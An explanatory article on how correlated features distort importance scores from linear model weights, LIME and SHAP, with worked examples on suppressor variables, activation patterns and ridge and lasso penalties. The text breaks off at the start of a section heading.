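# Feature importance with correlated inputs: when linear weights, LIME and SHAP mislead

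## What an importance score claims, and where independence comes in

In statistics and machine learning, feature importance methods give each input of a predictive model a number for how much that input matters. The inputs are called features, the number is an importance score, and the quantity the model predicts is the target. In a model of house prices, for example, floor area could be a feature and price would be the target. An attribution is an importance score for a single prediction, such as how much floor area contributed to the predicted price of a particular house. People use importance scores to check what a model relies on and to learn about the world the data describes. A score that serves one of these purposes can mislead badly when used for the other, chiefly when the features are correlated, as they are in most real data.

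### A linear model of house prices

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results:

predicted price = b + w₁ × (floor area) + w₂ × (number of rooms)

The multipliers w₁ and w₂ are the weights, which statisticians call coefficients, and b is a constant. Least squares, the usual way to fit such a model, picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors on the known prices. Many neural networks end in a linear head, a final layer that computes the output as a weighted sum of features the network has learned. A mistake in interpreting the house-price weights therefore carries over to large networks.

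A weight depends on its feature's unit. Switching floor area from square feet to square metres makes w₁ more than ten times larger but leaves every prediction the same. Standardisation removes the units by subtracting the feature's mean from every value and dividing by the standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean). Each weight then gives the change in the prediction when its feature changes by one standard deviation. This can change which features rank highest. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, models the wages of 534 people from a 1985 survey. Union membership has the largest raw weight, but age, experience and education have the largest weights after scaling by each feature's standard deviation.

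Standardising features does not remove the dependence between them. Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Independence is stricter and requires that knowing one variable gives no information about the other. Collinearity is strong linear dependence among features, so that one can largely predict a feature from the others. In the wage data, work experience is in effect age minus years of schooling minus six. The scikit-learn developers refitted their model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data. When the weight of experience was positive, the weight of age was negative, and vice versa. After they removed age, the weight of experience varied less.

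Floor area and number of bedrooms are also correlated, since larger houses tend to have more rooms. In *The Evaluation of Residential Living Space*, Rasmussen and Zuehlke (1988) fitted a linear model to 138 detached houses in Tallahassee, Florida, predicting the logarithm of the selling price from floor area, number of bedrooms and nine other features. An extra thousand square feet was associated with a price about 55% higher. An extra bedroom was associated with a price about 6% lower, although that estimate was too noisy to distinguish from zero. The bedroom weight compares houses of equal floor area, where one more bedroom means smaller rooms, so a negative weight need not mean that buyers dislike bedrooms. When Rasmussen and Zuehlke added squares and a product of the two features, so that the value of a bedroom could depend on the size of the house, an extra bedroom in a three-bedroom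 house of 1,800 square feet was associated with a price 5.4% higher. They also mention an earlier study by Bender and Hwang, in which the bedroom weight was significantly positive in some subsamples and significantly negative in others.

### Four meanings of "important"

Was the number of bedrooms important in Tallahassee, then? The question has no answer until someone says what the word means. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort the meanings by asking what it would take for a feature *not* to matter, which is a good way to keep them apart. Four of them come up constantly:

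- The model's output changes when the feature changes. Floor area fails this test if you can type any number into that field and the prediction never moves.
- The feature is associated with the target. Floor area fails if knowing it, and nothing else, does not help you guess the price.
- The feature adds predictive value beyond the other features. Floor area fails if a model refitted without it predicts just as well.
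- The feature causes the target. Floor area fails if enlarging actual houses would leave their prices where they were.

The first and last are easy to confuse, because both involve changing something and watching the result. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) distinguishes a variable in the world from the model input that records it. For example, someone can type a larger floor area into a form without building an extension to the house.

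An invented town shows how the four can disagree. All variables are standardised, and floor area and number of rooms correlate at 0.8. Buyers pay 0.7 standard deviations more for one extra standard deviation of floor area and 0.2 more for one of rooms, each with the other held fixed. The rest of the price is noise. Floor area then correlates with price at 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.86, and rooms at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. Dropping floor area from the best linear model leaves a further 17.6% of the variance in price unexplained, compared with 1.4% for dropping rooms. So far, floor area ranks above rooms on every measure.

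Now add one more column to the data: the floor area on file at the tax office, identical to the surveyor's figure. The houses and the buyers are the same as before. But the surveyor's figure no longer adds anything beyond the other features, because the tax record replaces it perfectly, while rooms still add their 1.4%. And what the model uses has become arbitrary. A model can put the whole 0.7 on the tax record, or on the surveyor's figure, or split it, and predict equally well. If it happens to use the tax record, the scores look like this:

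| Meaning of "important" | Floor area (surveyor) | Rooms | In first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output changes with it (weight) | 0 | 0.2 | Rooms |
| Associated with price (correlation) | 0.86 | 0.76 | Floor area |
| Adds predictive value (share of variance) | 0% | 1.4% | Rooms |
| Causes price (effect of one standard deviation) | 0.7 | 0.2 | Floor area |

The example needs the extra column because, with exactly two features, association and added value (both measured by squared error) always rank them in the same order, since dropping the better predictor leaves the worse one. With three or more features the two rankings can differ, and real datasets usually have many features. Exact copies are rare, but near copies have a milder version of the same effect. Raskutti and colleagues give the simple case of two identical features, where a model that uses one of them and a model that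 averages both give the same output for every input that can occur.

Added value depends on the kind of model you fit. The square of a floor area contains no information that the floor area lacks, but the squares and the product in the Tallahassee model cut the sum of squared errors by 18%, because a linear model cannot fit curves without them.

Even with only two features, one can affect the target but have no added value once the other is known. If a new room raised the price only by adding floor area, the number of rooms would affect price but add nothing once the floor area was known. Association doesn't reliably indicate cause either, with one exception. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a feature assigned at random is associated with the target exactly when it has an effect. This exception doesn't cover floor area, which isn't assigned at random. *xplainfi*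 (2026), a paper on an R package for these methods, makes the general point that feature importance does not imply a causal effect.

Which of the four definitions to use depends on the decision. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) say that association suits finding a cheap proxy when the full set of features is unavailable, while added value suits deciding whether another measurement is worth collecting. They also distinguish what a fitted model relies on from a feature's predictive value in the population. An attribution can describe the model's reliance accurately and still misstate the feature's value in the population.

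### What LIME, SHAP and permutation importance return

Models more complicated than a weighted sum have no weights attached to the original inputs, so people use general-purpose methods instead. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works on one prediction at a time. It fits a small linear model that imitates the original model near the input in question, and returns that linear model's weights, one per feature.

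SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also returns one number per feature for a single prediction. The numbers add up to the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. SHAP divides that gap among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Analysts often average the absolute values over many predictions to rank the features for the model as a whole.

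Permutation importance is how much a model's error rises when one feature's values are shuffled across examples, so that each house gets another house's floor area. It gives one number per feature for a whole dataset. Unlike LIME and the usual SHAP values, it needs the true values of the target, because it measures error, not just output.

### Where independence enters

Fitting a linear regression does not require independent features, because least squares finds the weights that predict best however correlated the features are. The weights lack a unique solution only when there is an exact linear dependence, like the duplicate floor area above, and even then the predictions on the data are well defined. Each weight still means the change in output per unit of its feature, with the others fixed.

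The sizes of the weights rank how strongly the inputs relate to the target only if the features are standardised and do not correlate with each other. Each weight is then proportional to that feature's own correlation with the target. If the features correlate, each weight also depends on the other features in the model. In the invented town, before the tax record was added, the weight for rooms was less than a third of the weight for floor area, but the correlation between rooms and price was nearly nine-tenths of that between floor area and price.

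The clearest case is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target by itself that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the example of lighting in photographs, where a model could detect an object better by using the background to correct for the light. Researchers disagree about whether such a feature should get a high score. *Feature salience* (2026) cites a proposal that a feature must be statistically associated with the target to count as important, which would make a large score for a suppressor an error. But if the score is meant to show what the model uses, a suppressor that the model relies on should not score zero. The classic definitions of a suppressor also partly contradict one another, according to *cc-Shapley* (2026).

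Even when features are independent, one that has no association with the target can still add information to the others. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, and both are flipped independently at random. You can't tell from one switch whether the lamp is on, but you can from both. Independence justifies only the reverse inference. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if a feature is independent of the others and adds nothing beyond them, it has no association with the target.

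Permutation importance also requires a form of independence. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a non-zero score establishes an association with the target only if the feature is independent of the other features among examples with the same target value. The lamp violates this condition, because when it is on, the position of one switch determines the position of the other. In a simulation, Ewald and colleagues generated a feature x₁ and a nearly exact copy x₂, neither related to the target, and trained a linear model with interaction terms on these and three other features. The fitted model was very accurate and contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts cancel on real examples, but shuffling x₁ alone breaks the correlation that makes them cancel. The error then jumps, and x₁ gets a positive importance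 score despite having no relation to the target.

LIME and common forms of SHAP both vary features without regard to the dependence between them. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) points out that SHAP replaces a missing feature with values drawn from that feature's overall distribution, and that LIME treats the features as independent. As a result, either method may run the model on a house with nine rooms in 600 square feet. This input is off-distribution, meaning that its combination of values would rarely or never occur in the data, and the training data did not determine what the model should output for it. Another version of SHAP respects the dependence, but it measures something different. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two versions agree only when the features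 are mutually independent.

How much this matters in practice is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one. Derivations establish what must happen under stated assumptions, but not how often real data meet them. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the rule that produces the target, so a ranking can be compared with the right answer, but only for that rule. With real datasets the right answer is unknown, but researchers can check whether a ranking changes when they retrain the model or remove a feature. In neural networks, they can also alter a learned feature and record what happens to the output, which tests what the model uses but not how the feature relates to the target.

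## Derivations for linear models: why weights can rank inputs wrongly

Least squares has an exact solution, so the effect of correlation on a linear model's weights follows from algebra. Subtract each variable's mean, so that the constant b drops out, and write x for the list of features, y for the target and w for the list of weights. The weights with the smallest average squared error are

w = Cov(x,x)⁻¹ Cov(x,y)

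Covariance is correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two variables. Cov(x,y) lists the covariance of each feature with the target. Cov(x,x) is the matrix of the features' covariances with one another, with their variances on the diagonal. The formula comes from a single requirement, that the model's errors have zero covariance with every feature. If a feature still covaried with the errors, a small change to its weight would reduce them. For feature j the requirement is

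Cov(xⱼ,x₁)w₁ + Cov(xⱼ,x₂)w₂ + … = Cov(xⱼ,y)

and multiplying by the inverse matrix solves all these equations together.

If every variable is standardised and the features are uncorrelated, every variance is 1 and the covariances between different features are zero. Equation j then simplifies so that wⱼ equals the correlation of feature j with the target. If the features are correlated, the equation also includes the terms with nonzero covariances between feature j and other features.

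### Two correlated features

Call the two features' correlations with the target r₁ and r₂, and their correlation with each other ρ. The equations are w₁ + ρw₂ = r₁ and ρw₁ + w₂ = r₂, and their solution is

w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²)

w₂ = (r₂ − ρr₁) / (1 − ρ²)

In the invented town, price has a correlation of 0.86 with floor area and 0.76 with the number of rooms, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Calculating the weights from these correlations gives back the original 0.7 for floor area and 0.2 for rooms.

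Suppose instead that r₁ = 0.6, r₂ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.8. Then w₁ = (0.6 − 0.32)/0.36 ≈ 0.78 and w₂ = (0.4 − 0.48)/0.36 ≈ −0.22. The weight on x₂ is negative even though the target tends to rise with x₂. If x₂ were related to the target only through x₁, its correlation with the target would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, but it is only 0.4. So among examples with the same x₁, those with a higher x₂ tend to have slightly lower targets, and w₂ measures this relationship.

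When all three correlations are positive, the weaker feature's weight turns negative as soon as ρ exceeds r₂/r₁, which is two-thirds here. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, state this condition and work through a series of cases. In all of them x₁ has a correlation of 0.44 with the target:

| Case | ρ | r₂ | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
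| Independence | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Redundancy | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Negative suppression | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| Classical suppression | 0.60 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| Reciprocal suppression | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 |

According to Nickerson and Brown, researchers often seem to assume that only independence and redundancy can happen, although redundancy is the most common situation. In the three suppression rows, w₁ is larger than the feature's own correlation. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) gives an example in which birth weight has a weak negative correlation with adult blood pressure. Adult weight tends to rise with both, so when it is added to the model, the formula gives birth weight a more strongly negative weight.

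*Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences* reports simulations with brain size and body size as the features, in which the signs of weights reversed over a large and biologically relevant range of correlations. For example, if body size correlates at 0.5 with the outcome and at 0.9 with brain size, brain size gets a negative weight whenever its own correlation with the outcome is positive but below 0.45. The simulations show which correlations produce reversals, but not how often real datasets have such correlations.

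A reversed sign is not always a mistake. Nickerson and Brown show that it occurs under the same condition as Simpson's paradox, in which the trend across a whole population is the opposite of the trend within each group. In one study of kidney stones, a keyhole operation succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. But open surgery had the higher success rate both for large stones (73% against 69%) and for small ones (93% against 87%). Surgeons had used open surgery mostly on large stones, where both operations failed more often. A patient choosing an operation needs the comparison at a fixed stone size, but the overall percentages are appropriate for predicting outcomes when only the type of operation is known.

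With exactly two standardised features, correlation can change the sign of a weight but never which weight is larger in size. The formulas give

w₁² − w₂² = (r₁² − r₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

so the feature with the stronger correlation always has the larger weight. This stops being true with three. Let x₁ and x₂ each correlate at 0.6 with the target and at 0.9 with each other, and let x₃ correlate at 0.4 with the target and not at all with the other features. The weights are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.40, so the feature with the weakest relation to the target ranks first.

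### A large weight on a channel without signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, constructed cases where a heavily weighted feature has no relation to the target whatsoever. One sensor picks up a brain signal s together with a distractor d, such as the heartbeat. Another sensor picks up only the distractor:

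x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The target is s, which is independent of d. Since x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, the best weights are [1, −1]. The general formula gives the same result. The covariance of x₂ with the target is zero, so the equation for x₂ is Var(d)w₁ + Var(d)w₂ = 0, which forces w₂ = −w₁. Anyone who treated the size of the weights as importance would conclude that both sensors carry the brain signal equally.

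Here x₂ is a suppressor variable. *cc-Shapley* connects suppression with collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, as the signal and the distractor, the heartbeat, both influence x₁. The two are independent overall, but among recordings with the same x₁, a stronger heartbeat means a weaker signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, but if normal blood pressure depends on age, a model might still need age to correct the reading.

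In a further example from the 2013 paper, the channel without signal gets the larger weight. Two classes, say imagined movements of the left and right hand, have mean readings of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Around these means the readings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same covariance matrix in both classes:

[1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The semicolon separates the rows. The distribution of x₂ is identical in the two classes, so x₂ by itself contains no information about the class. For data like these the best possible classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the inverse of the covariance matrix by the difference between the class means. Leaving out a constant factor, the result is

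[0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] × [3, 0] = [0.45, 0.90]

so the weights are proportional to [1, 2], and x₂ has twice the weight of x₁.

Within each class, the noise in x₁ and the noise in x₂ tend to have opposite signs, so adding 2x₂ to x₁ cancels much of the noise. The within-class variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42, while the class means stay 3 apart. Haufe and colleagues report that the correlation with the class label rises from 0.83 to 0.92. If the classes are equally common, adding 2x₂ cuts the share of misclassified examples from about 7% to about 1%.

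Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the general expression. If the noise in the two channels has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only x₁ contains signal, then

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁/s₂

A suppressor that varies very little can thus have a very large weight, partly because of its units. *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations*, a brain-recording study, mentions that electrodes with large voltage changes can likewise get small weights, and vice versa.

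Standardising removes the effect of units. In the hand-movement example, x₁ has a variance of 1.02 within the classes plus 1.5² from the gap between them, or 3.27 in total, so its standard deviation is about 1.81. The standard deviation of x₂ is about 0.39. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives 1.81 for x₁ and 0.77 for x₂. This ranks the features correctly, as standardised weights always do when there are only two. But x₂ still has 43% of the weight of x₁, even though its correlation with the class is zero.

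With a third sensor, the ranking can be wrong even after standardising. Suppose that x₁ = s + d + e₁, x₂ = d and x₃ = s + d + e₃, where the signal s, the distractor d and the noise terms e₁ and e₃ are independent and all have variance 1. The best linear prediction of s is (x₁ + x₃ − 2x₂)/3. On the standardised scale, the weights of x₁ and x₃ are both 0.58 and the weight of x₂ is −0.67, so x₂ ranks first by absolute weight even though it is the only sensor that contains no signal.

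### The activation pattern

The weights specify how to combine the channels into an output. Haufe and colleagues propose looking at the opposite relation, how strongly that output is present in each channel, which they call the activation pattern. Write ŝ for the model's output and describe the channels as

x = aŝ + ε

where a is the pattern and ε is whatever is left over, uncorrelated with ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Cov(x,ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Because ŝ is the weighted sum of the features, Cov(x,ŝ) also equals Cov(x,x)w. Therefore

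a = Cov(x,x)w / Var(ŝ)

For a model with one output, dividing by Var(ŝ) divides every entry of the pattern by the same number, so the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix times the weights.

For the heartbeat example, this product is [Var(s), 0], which is zero for the distractor channel. For the hand-movement classifier, the overall covariance matrix is [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]. Multiplying it by [1, 2] gives 3.27 − 0.60 = 2.67 for x₁ and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for x₂. The pattern is proportional to [1, 0], which is correct because all the class information is in x₁.

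With least-squares weights, the covariance matrix in the formula cancels its own inverse, so the pattern is just Cov(x,y), the covariance of each feature with the target. Anyone can compute this without fitting a model, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. The pattern and the covariance differ when a model has a penalty on its weights or minimises something other than squared error, and the pattern can still be computed when there is no known target.

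Haufe and colleagues also ran a simulation with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each and fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier, with and without penalties on the weights. The weights' correlation with the true map of the signal was only 0.44 without a penalty, and 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on the type. The activation patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99, and the plain covariance of each channel with the label did as well. Every map of the weights showed large values in a corner of the grid that contained the distractor and no signal, and these values were stable across datasets. The scoring favours the patterns, because the researchers compared every map with the true activation pattern, which a model's weights need not match. Still, the results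 show that the weights can differ greatly from that pattern when a strong distractor reaches many channels.

Haufe and colleagues checked this on real data, recorded from a resting person with 59 electrodes. An electrical source in the brain produces a smooth field over the scalp. For the five components they extracted, the best match between a single source's field and the activation pattern had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights.

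The pattern has limits of its own:

- It describes the model's output, which may be a poor copy of the target. If the model extracts the signal badly, the remaining noise shows up in the pattern, so Haufe and colleagues advise checking the model's accuracy first.
- It doesn't separate correlated causes. A channel that records some other process gets a non-zero entry if that process correlates with the target.
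- It depends on units. A loud artefact with a tiny correlation with the target can have a larger covariance than a faint but relevant signal. Using correlations avoids this but understates channels where other noise is strong, and in the simulation the plain correlations matched the true map at 0.87.
- The derivation is for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to non-linear ones.

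The sign of the pattern also needs careful interpretation, because class labels, penalties and correlated sources can all affect it. For this reason, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the pattern's absolute size.

An activation pattern does not show which features the model's accuracy depends on. Wilming and colleagues prove that, in their model, the suppressor's entry in the pattern is exactly zero and that setting its weight to zero or shuffling its values increases the error. In the hand-movement example, a lab that discarded x₂ because of its zero entry and refitted the classifier would raise its error rate from 1% to 7%.

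### Duplicated features, ridge and lasso

Suppression gives weight to a feature unrelated to the target, while redundancy can leave a closely related feature with little or no weight. If two features are identical, Cov(x,x) has no inverse, and least squares determines only the sum of their weights. Many analysts add a penalty on large weights, which can determine how that sum is divided between the two features. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the quantity it minimises, and the lasso adds λ times the sum of their absolute values, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

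Suppose the weights on two identical features must sum to 0.7. The ridge penalty is 0.7²λ = 0.49λ if one copy gets all the weight and (0.35² + 0.35²)λ = 0.245λ if both get the same weight, so ridge splits the weight evenly. The lasso penalty is 0.7λ for every split into non-negative parts, so all of these splits are equally good solutions. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove both results in general in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. Their elastic net combines the two penalties and also gives identical features equal weights.

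Breheny's course notes from the University of Iowa give an example with just two observations, one with x₁ = x₂ = y = 1 and one with all three equal to −1. If the lasso penalty strength λ is below 1, any two non-negative weights that add up to 1 − λ solve the lasso problem. With λ = 0.2, the solution could be (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) or anything in between. The elastic net has a single solution, in which both weights equal (1 − λ₁)/(2 + λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of its lasso and ridge penalties.

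Both ridge and the lasso can distort a ranking. Ridge makes information look less important the more columns record it. With two copies at 0.35 each, an unrelated feature with a weight of 0.5 moves into first place, although the shared information is worth 0.7. With the lasso, a zero may mean only that the weight happened to go to the other copy. This can also happen with near copies. Zou and Hastie prove that the gap between two elastic-net weights of the same sign shrinks to zero as the features' correlation approaches 1, but the lasso has no such guarantee. They were concerned with gene data, which often have thousands of features and fewer than 100 samples. Genes in the same biological pathway can be highly correlated, and a lasso model tends to pick one gene from such a group, so a biologist would be wrong to treat the others as irrelevant.

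Dropping a feature and refitting the model does not correct the ranking, because when two features are duplicates, dropping either one leaves the fit unchanged. Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping*, say that this importance measure approaches zero when features are correlated. This holds for redundant features but not for suppressors. In Nickerson and Brown's example of classical suppression, x₂ is uncorrelated with the target, yet adding it raises the share of variance explained from 19% to 30%. It would add nothing if it were also uncorrelated with x₁.

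A penalty can also change a weight's sign. Zou and Hastie show that ridge regression on standardised features works as if it divided every correlation between features by 1 + λ and then shrank all the weights by the same factor. In the earlier example with r₁ = 0.6, r₂ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.8, the weight of x₂ is therefore negative for λ below 0.2, zero at 0.2 and positive above it. At λ = 1, the weights of x₁ and x₂ are 0.26 and 0.10. Analysts usually choose λ to make predictions accurate, but here that choice would also determine whether x₂ appears to raise or lower the target.

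### Sampling error

None of the results above depends on having too little data. An infinite dataset would still give −0.22 for the reversed weight and [1, −1] for the two sensors. Warnings about collinearity are often about a different problem, that weights estimated from a limited sample vary from one sample to the next. With two features, correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by the variance inflation factor,

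1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.8 this factor is about 2.8. At ρ = 0.95 it is about 10.3, which makes the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) √10.3, or about 3.2, times as large as with uncorrelated features. Using about ten times as many examples would bring the standard error back to where it would have been. Inflated sampling error seems to be why the weights of age and experience swapped signs in the scikit-learn wage model.

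The variance inflation factor depends only on the correlation between the features, so it cannot show whether a sign has reversed. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports a case of suppression with a factor of 1.10, about the same as in all the study's other analyses. With two features, a factor of 1.10 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3 between them. By the formula, that is enough to reverse the sign of a feature's weight if its correlation with the target is 0.1 and the other feature's is 0.6. Refitting on resampled data helps to distinguish sampling error from suppression, since a sign that flips between samples points to sampling error. A stable sign is not evidence for or against suppression, and more data only makes the estimate of a suppressor's weight more precise.

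### When a ranking by weight is sound

One could reply to these examples that the weights describe the fitted function exactly, and that the mistake is to read a weight as evidence that an input is related to the target. One study with semi-simulated brain recordings defends maps of the weights, and the same dispute arises over probes on language models.

The reply is right about the function, but "the model uses x₂" can still mean two things. In the 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues consider a feature x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is independent of the target y. The best weights are [1, 1], and the output is exactly y. If x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes with it and the output stays the same, but editing only the recorded x₂ changes the output. If the features were independent, the same weights would mean that the model was adding up separate pieces of information. Haufe and colleagues apply this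 to a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. An auditor cannot tell from the weight alone whether the model is exploiting a link between sex and job performance in the data or removing sex-related variation from another feature.

A ranking by the size of the weights is sound under different conditions, depending on its purpose:

- **How far the output moves.** The changes in the features have to be comparable, for instance one standard deviation each, and it has to make sense to change one feature while the others stay fixed. Correlation doesn't make this ranking wrong, though it can make the changes unrealistic.
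- **Association with the target.** The features have to be standardised and uncorrelated, which, according to the 2013 paper, real brain recordings hardly ever are. With exactly two standardised features the order is right regardless, but the signs may not be.
- **Added predictive value.** The features have to be standardised and equally predictable from one another. Dropping a feature from a least-squares model lowers the share of variance explained by w²(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that feature's own variance that the other features can predict.
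- **Causal effect.** The model has to include the common causes of the features and the target, and exclude variables that the target itself affects. The weights contain no information about whether it does.

The data also have to determine the weights, with sampling errors smaller than the differences between the weights being ranked. Decorrelating the features first does not reliably rank the original features by association, because each new feature can be a mixture of the old ones. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* applies one such transformation, called sphering, to the two-channel suppressor model, and the suppressor still gets a non-zero weight.

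## How LIME and SHAP sample inputs as if they were independent

LIME and SHAP score features by running the model on artificial inputs, so how they build those inputs determines how correlation affects the scores. On a linear model, the scores essentially reflect the weights, so they mislead wherever the weights do. On a more flexible model, the artificial inputs add another source of error.

### Tabular LIME, step by step

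Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a general recipe: alter the input many times, run the model on the altered copies, give more weight to copies close to the original, and fit a simple model to the results. For text, altering means removing words, and for images it means greying out patches. The version for tables of numbers comes from the accompanying Python package, lime. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed its default procedure, based on the code as of April 2022:

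1. Split each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and record the mean and standard deviation within each bin.
2. Draw 5,000 artificial points. For each feature separately, pick one of the four bins at random, then draw a value from a bell curve with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Run the model on every point.
4. Weight the points by proximity. A point has weight 1 if all its values fall in the same bins as the original input, and less for every feature that falls in a different bin.
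5. Recode each feature as 1 if its value is in the same bin as the original input and 0 if not. Fit a linear model to these ones and zeros by weighted least squares with a small ridge penalty, and report its coefficients.

Step 2 discards the correlations. Garreau and von Luxburg write that however strongly two features correlate in the training data, "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling". If the features are age and years of work experience, all sixteen pairs of bins are equally likely. One point in sixteen therefore combines an age from the youngest quarter with experience from the top quarter, a combination hardly any real worker has.

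The weighting in step 4 doesn't remove such points. The weight is exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features in a different bin from the input's and ν is a width setting. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d features. A point that differs from the input in every feature then has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, however many features there are. The fitted linear model, called the surrogate, is therefore only loosely local.

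### What LIME returns for a linear model

The package has an option to skip the binning and fit the surrogate to the feature values themselves. If the model being explained is linear, its outputs at the 5,000 points are an exact weighted sum of the features, so least squares fits them with zero error by recovering the model's own weights. The proximity weights make no difference because there is no error to trade off between near and far points. The default ridge penalty is too small to matter with 5,000 points.

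Without binning, LIME's coefficients are slopes per standard deviation of the training data, according to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026). For a linear model, LIME therefore returns the standardised weights. For the hand-movement classifier, these were 1.81 for x₁ and 0.77 for x₂, even though x₂ has no correlation with the class. LIME would report the same two numbers for every recording.

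*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, even for nonlinear models, a version of LIME for continuous features agrees on average with SmoothGrad if both use the same Gaussian noise. SmoothGrad averages the model's slope over noisy copies of the input. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the average is again the weights.

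With the default binning, the coefficient of feature j on a linear model is

wⱼ × (mean of xⱼ in the input's bin − mean of xⱼ in the other three bins)

where the means are over the artificial points. The other features drop out because LIME drew them independently of xⱼ, so their average contribution is the same whether xⱼ falls in the input's bin or not. For a bell-shaped feature, the difference in brackets is about four times as large in the outer bins as in the inner ones. Two people can therefore get different rankings from the same linear model, depending on which of their values are unusual.

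Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's weights and that an unused feature gets zero, apart from sampling noise. They call the proportionality desirable, and it is for someone who wants to know what the model computes. But it also means that a suppressor variable with a large weight gets a large LIME coefficient. In the simplified version of tabular LIME that *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyses, changing the width setting can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

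### Kernel SHAP, step by step

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a function v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Such a set is a coalition. With no features known, v is the average prediction, and with all of them known it is the actual prediction. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

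where M is the number of features, |S| is the number in the coalition, and the sum runs over all coalitions that do not contain j. The factorials have a simple meaning. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order and note how much v changes when you reveal feature j. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With two features it is

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

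There are 2^M coalitions, so exact calculation soon becomes too slow. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, put the practical limit at about ten features. Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's approximation for any kind of model:

1. Choose a set of background rows, usually real examples from the training data.
2. Sample some of the coalitions.
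3. For each coalition, build one artificial row from each background row. Features in the coalition keep the values of the input under study, and the rest take the background row's values. The model's average output over these rows is the estimate of v(S).
4. Fit the sum φ₀ + (φⱼ for every j in S) to the estimates of v(S) by weighted least squares. The fitted numbers are the attributions.

The weight of a coalition in step 4 is

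(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, every coalition of one or three features has a weight of 0.25, and every coalition of two has 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the attributions to add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression gives the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition with its exact v(S). They present Kernel SHAP as linear LIME with different weights and no penalty.

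In Patel's experiment on census data, the model had 12 features and therefore 4,096 possible coalitions. For each explanation, Patel sampled 1,500 coalitions and combined each with 40 background rows, creating 60,000 artificial rows to explain one person's prediction.

### The line where independence enters

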